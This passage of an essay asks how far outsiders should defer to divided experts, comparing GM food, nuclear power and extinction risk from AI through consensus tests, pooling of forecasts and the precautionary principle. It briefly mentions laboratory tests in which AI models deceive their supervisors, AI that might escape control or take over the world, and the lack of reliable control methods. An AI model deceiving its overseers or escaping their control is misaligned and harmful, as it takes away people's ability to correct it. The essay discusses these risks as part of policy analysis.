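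Experts may also hide their disagreements. Miller describes a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation, in which leading geneticists concealed major differences over safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller argues that a consensus is likely to reflect knowledge when three conditions hold. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean much the same thing by the claim. Several kinds of evidence must appear to support the claim. The experts must also be socially diverse, for example in their employers, funders and backgrounds. To show why the third condition matters, Miller imagines a consensus that second-hand smoke does not cause lung cancer. Many kinds of study seem to support this consensus, but it becomes suspect once we learn that tobacco companies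 helped pay for all of them.

The table applies Goldman's five tests and then Miller's three.

| Test | Safety of GM foods on sale | Deaths from nuclear power so far | Extinction risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Defenders have answered the main claims of harm | Outsiders can check most of the assumptions | Both sides leave objections unanswered |
| Agreement | Near consensus | Close, except on Chernobyl's long-term toll | None on the size of the risk |
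| Standing | Most major scientific bodies on one side | UN bodies and academies accept the main facts | Eminent researchers on both sides |
| Interests | Companies fund some studies, but public bodies reach similar conclusions | Some assessors have ties to nuclear power | Strong on both sides |
| Past accuracy | Biologists worried too much in 1975 | Engineers were overconfident about future accidents | Researchers underestimated AI progress |
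| Shared standards | Mostly | Mostly, except for low doses | Weak: even the outcome varies |
| Varied evidence | Feeding, chemical, livestock and disease data | Accident records, cancer registries, dose studies | Arguments, analogies, laboratory tests |
| Social diversity | Many countries, public and private employers | Many countries, including critics of nuclear power | Many countries, but few women and some close-knit groups |

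The scientists who assess nuclear power argue openly about low doses of radiation, so they are less likely to be hiding a disagreement about the confirmed deaths. GM food has the most varied evidence of the three, because its feeding, livestock and disease data have different weaknesses.

Experts do not agree on the size of the risk from AI, so there is no consensus on it for Miller's conditions to explain, but the conditions are useful for judging the weaker claims that many experts have endorsed. Miller describes a 1994 UN conference on population at which governments agreed on a text partly because each could interpret its key terms differently. The 22-word statement on extinction has a similar weakness, because it gives no probability. The UN panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. This claim is more specific, and someone could refute it by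 producing such a method. Readers have more reason to defer to it than to any estimate of the probability of extinction.

### How thousands of experts can count as three

Goldman's point about followers also applies to experts who only partly depend on one another. Averaging many estimates is useful because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but an error that everyone shares remains in the average. Suppose all the estimates have errors of the same typical size, and let *r* be the average correlation between two experts' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* estimates is then as precise as the average of

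n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of experts. If the 2,778 people in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had all answered the same question, with a correlation of 0.3, their effective number would be

2,778 ÷ (1 + 2,777 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 2,778 experts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

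Doubling the size of the survey would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.3 the effective number cannot exceed 3.33. Adding a second group whose errors were unrelated to the first group's would double the effective number. This is a good reason to also ask superforecasters, security specialists and others who learned about AI in different ways.

The 0.3 figure is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors in extinction estimates without knowing the right answer. The wide spread of researchers' estimates does not show that the correlation is low, because estimates that differ widely can still all be too high or all too low. Researchers who have read the same few arguments, or who are influenced in the same way by a survey's format, probably share some of their errors.

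The formula discounts surveys about GM food just as heavily. Few of the 3,748 AAAS members in Pew's survey had studied the subject, and many presumably relied on the same reports. At a correlation of 0.3, their opinions would also count as about three independent ones. This barely weakens the case for GM food, which rests mainly on the studies. There are no comparable studies of extinction from AI, so assessments of that risk depend more on expert opinion.

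### Combining different estimates

Suppose five experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Someone who wants a single number can take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. Calculating the last means dividing each probability by the probability that extinction won't happen, multiplying the five results, taking the fifth root and converting it back into a probability. The table also shows what happens if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

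| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer is one in a million | Highest answer is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The median is less affected by careless or insincere answers, while the mean suits someone who thinks any of the experts could be right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean with a simpler case where one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric method gives about 3.2%.

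The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether one combines the experts' estimates before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose all five experts see a test result that is five times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by five. The geometric method gives 15% in either order, while the mean gives 43% if one combines the estimates first and 29% if the experts update first. Supporters of the geometric method also cite two large comparisons in which it predicted outcomes better than the mean or the median, though these can't show how well it works for extinction.

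The weakness of the geometric mean is that one very low answer can dominate it. Seven participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, which would make the geometric mean zero whatever everyone else said.

The best way to average experts' forecasts depends on why they disagree. If each expert has noticed different evidence, the geometric mean is attractive. If they hold incompatible views about how the world works, at most one view can be right, and the arithmetic mean is more suitable. The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters traced much of their disagreement to basic assumptions, which favours the arithmetic mean. But a government that would act the same way whether the risk was 3.5% or 13.2% doesn't need to choose between the two means.

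### What deference means when experts are divided

When experts disagree, they share no single figure that a person could adopt, but a person can still defer to them by becoming as uncertain as they are as a group. For many people, that would be a large change. Someone who is sure that AI cannot cause extinction, or sure that it will, is far more confident than the field as a whole.

Disagreement among experts thus seems to rule out confidence that AI is safe. In the 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%. A person taking a weighted average of the answers would have to give these researchers less than 1% of the total weight to get a probability below 0.1%. That requires a strong reason to think they are nearly all wrong. This argument does depend on taking the answers at face value, though, and college graduates' estimates fell enormously after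 they saw examples of very rare events.

Dissent among experts is not enough by itself to justify withholding judgment. About one AAAS member in eight did not call GM food safe, and hundreds of people signed a statement denying a consensus, yet it is reasonable to be confident that the GM foods on sale are safe. Outsiders can examine the studies that reported harm, identify their flaws and compare them with other kinds of evidence. On AI, outsiders do not yet have comparable evidence that would let them set either side aside.

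### The argument that the estimates are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton critics of exaggerated claims about AI, draw a different conclusion from the spread of answers. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must be able to explain the basis for a policy that limits people's freedom. A forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar past events or with a tested theory. Insurers have data on past car crashes. Astronomers use both data and theory for asteroids, because they can count small impacts, estimate how often large ones happen, and calculate how large an impact would cause a global disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities of extinction from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they think forecasters have neither relevant data nor a tested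 theory.

They also argue that forecasters can't prove their skill at judging very unlikely events. In their example, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the other forecaster would score better on one standard measure. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

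That conclusion is too strong, because the example mixes the exaggerated forecasts with millions of others. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, when the real chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%, so seeing none would be some evidence that the forecasts were exaggerated. The greater difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that being good at forecasting other rare events may not make someone good at forecasting extinction from AI.

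Their doubts about the numbers are reasonable, but they also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that the uncertainty applies to the case against restrictions too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

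Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk but do not examine them, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. This is a principle about liberty that someone can accept or reject without making a factual mistake. But for GM food and nuclear power, governments often place the burden on developers and operators instead. In Europe a company must satisfy regulators before selling most GM foods, and a British reactor operator must produce a safety case. Anyone who approves of those rules needs a reason to treat AI differently. One possible reason is that regulators know how to test a new maize for toxins but don't yet know how to test an AI for a tendency to escape control. But not knowing how to test AI hardly makes it safer, even though it makes a testing rule harder to write.

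They recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk were negligible. Englander asked whether such policies should also help if the risk is high. With that addition the recommendation seems sensible, but governments will still have to judge how likely disaster is when making some choices. For example, a long halt to AI development might save everyone if the risk is high, but it might give up large benefits for nothing if the risk is negligible.

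Waiting for firmer evidence also has risks. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence expresses some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor, because policies based on established science are usually better than policies based on speculation. But it notes that in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, roughly 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. AI could become dangerous much faster. The post still expresses hope that researchers will agree on enough in time to support serious technical standards, because today's AI systems give them a lot to study.

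### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the world to stop developing more powerful AI, see the disagreement among experts as a warning sign that the field is immature. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature field don't disagree so much about how a machine works. They point out that two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, fear superintelligent AI, while the third, Yann LeCun, dismisses the danger.

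Yudkowsky and Soares say a field's immaturity is usually reassuring, because people can't build a powerful device before they understand it. Physicists who were still arguing about the structure of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb. But companies produce AI by training it, and they can make it more capable without understanding how it works inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists somehow growing ever larger bombs while still arguing about the basic principles.

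This is a good answer to anyone who finds the lack of consensus comforting. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it does not show the worried side is right. The bomb analogy assumes that a more capable AI is more destructive, which is part of what the experts disagree about. Engineers also built steam engines for more than a century before physicists had a good theory of heat. Boilers exploded and killed people, but no explosion could kill everyone, and engineers learned from each one. A field's immaturity is much more dangerous if its first serious accident could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

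Part of the disagreement is also about how governments will respond, which even a complete theory of how AI works would not settle.

Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to study the arguments and judge for themselves. Goldman's account suggests this is difficult, since novices are badly placed to check expert arguments. Weeks of study hardly changed the sceptics' estimates in the adversarial collaboration. Readers who find one side obviously right should be a little suspicious of that feeling, because many well-informed people disagree.

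### The precautionary argument against GM crops

The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a threat of serious and irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply it to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction because experts generally agree that it is not zero, even though they disagree about its size. But "not zero" is a very low standard, and a well-known group of risk analysts used similar reasoning against GM crops in 2014.

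In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues distinguish ordinary harm from ruin, which is total and irreversible. A gambler can keep playing after losing some money, but not after losing everything. Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. If each new technology had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity, the chance of ruin after 10,000 such technologies would be 63%. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so that no benefit could justify any real chance of it.

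Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to GM crops but not to small-scale nuclear power. A reactor accident is mostly local, and people have studied the risks in detail. GM plants can spread and breed with wild ones, and people all over the world eat them. The authors also reject the defence that nothing has gone wrong so far, comparing it to surviving a round of Russian roulette. They have a point, because thirty years without ruin would be quite compatible with a risk of several per cent a year. Confidence that GM crops won't destroy humanity has to come mainly from knowing how plants and ecosystems work.

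Critics made several replies, some of which also work against precaution on AI.

One argument treats ruin as an infinite harm, so that no chance of it is acceptable. In The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), Steven Novella imagines an experiment that could lead to cheap, clean fusion power but has a one in a trillion chance of destroying the Earth, and he would go ahead with it. If he is right, a tiny chance of ruin can be worth taking, for AI as well as for GM crops. A rule against any chance of ruin also gives no guidance if refusing a technology carries some chance of ruin too. But people who worry about AI don't need to assume infinite harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which is enough to justify great effort to prevent it. Biologists have given no comparable estimate for GM crops.

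A second reply is that GM crops pose no special kind of risk. Grist's *Dealing with the rational fear about GMOs and global catastrophe* accepts that a self-replicating organism could in theory cause global ruin, but points out that this is true of every seed farmers plant. Natural microbes, for example, filled the air with oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago, probably killing much of life at the time. Since the alternative to breeding plants is starvation, the useful question is whether GM plants are riskier than others. AI has no such baseline, because people have never lived alongside machines more capable than themselves. The Grist article gives an AI that takes over the world as an example of something that would deserve precaution. Someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary technology can still use this reply, but whether it will is disputed.

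The strongest reply is that the imagined disaster contradicts biology. Parrott Lab, a plant-genetics group at the University of Georgia, describes a scenario in which added genes make a crop so attractive that the whole world plants it, until a disease wipes it out and everyone starves. The group objects that this ignores biological constraints. Novella adds that even invasive species, which he considers far riskier than GM crops, damage ecosystems without destroying them. AI sceptics likewise point to practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places. But an AI, unlike a maize plant, might plan around obstacles, and specialists disagree about whether it could succeed.

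Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs* also objects that Taleb's case that GM crops risk ruin relies on conjecture and a few mostly suspect studies, none of which pointed to anything like the end of life on Earth. The same objection applies to AI. Laboratory tests in which models deceive their supervisors are better evidence than the discredited rat studies, but they do not demonstrate extinction either. Anyone who rejects the GM argument only because it is speculative should reject the AI argument too.

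Finally, Novella argues that doing without a technology has drawbacks. Without GM crops, farmers might need more land or more pesticide. Taleb and colleagues reply that using GM crops against hunger is like playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, but that comparison holds only if GM crops might cause a catastrophe. Doing without AI has drawbacks too, because AI could cure diseases that will otherwise kill many people. How much weight those cures deserve depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction, so the potential benefits alone can't settle the matter.

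It is therefore consistent to reject the precautionary argument against GM crops and accept a version of it for AI. That version has to be modest, because a rule that forbids every technology with any chance of ruin would treat both technologies the same way. A modest version would call for special caution when a technology could plausibly cause irreversible harm to everyone and many relevant specialists take the possibility seriously. The claim about AI meets that test, unlike the claim about GM crops.

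Taleb and colleagues would object to relying on specialists. They argue that to understand a gambler's risk of ruin at roulette, one should ask a probability expert rather than the carpenter who made the wheel. The economist Jason Lusk, quoted in Grist, replies that the probability expert has to know how the wheel is made, including whether it is balanced. In the AI debate, superforecasters correspond to the probability expert and AI researchers to the carpenter. Neither group has both kinds of knowledge, which is one more reason not to rely on either alone.

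### One rule for public fear

A government that approves GM food despite public fear is relying on scientists who are less worried than the public. At first sight it should treat AI the same way, because AI experts are also less concerned than the public. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a separate Pew survey in June 2025, the public figure was 50%, up from 37% in 2021. These polls came before the warnings of September 2026, so public concern may be greater now.

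Ignoring public fear whenever experts are calmer is a bad rule. It would dismiss fear of AI as well as fear of GM food, even though many researchers who are optimistic about AI also see a serious chance of disaster. The public may also be worried about jobs, fraud or their children's schooling rather than extinction. The Pew comparison shows that experts and the public differ in mood, but it doesn't show whether the public overestimates any particular danger.

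A better rule is that a government should set aside a widespread belief about safety only when nearly all the relevant specialists reject it and their agreement rests on varied evidence that outsiders can examine. Under this rule, a government could approve tested GM foods that many people wrongly think are dangerous, but it could not dismiss fear of extinction from AI as ignorance, because many specialists share that fear. Their concern does not prove the fear correct or justify certainty of disaster.

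The rule could also work against people who now benefit from it. If AI researchers came to agree, on good evidence, that extinction was practically impossible, a government would have to set aside even strong public fear of it.

Even if people set aside their own beliefs about safety, their wishes still count on policy questions, such as whether to label GM food or how much risk to accept for AI's benefits. The public and the experts were closer on AI policy than in how they felt about AI. In a Pew survey, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.
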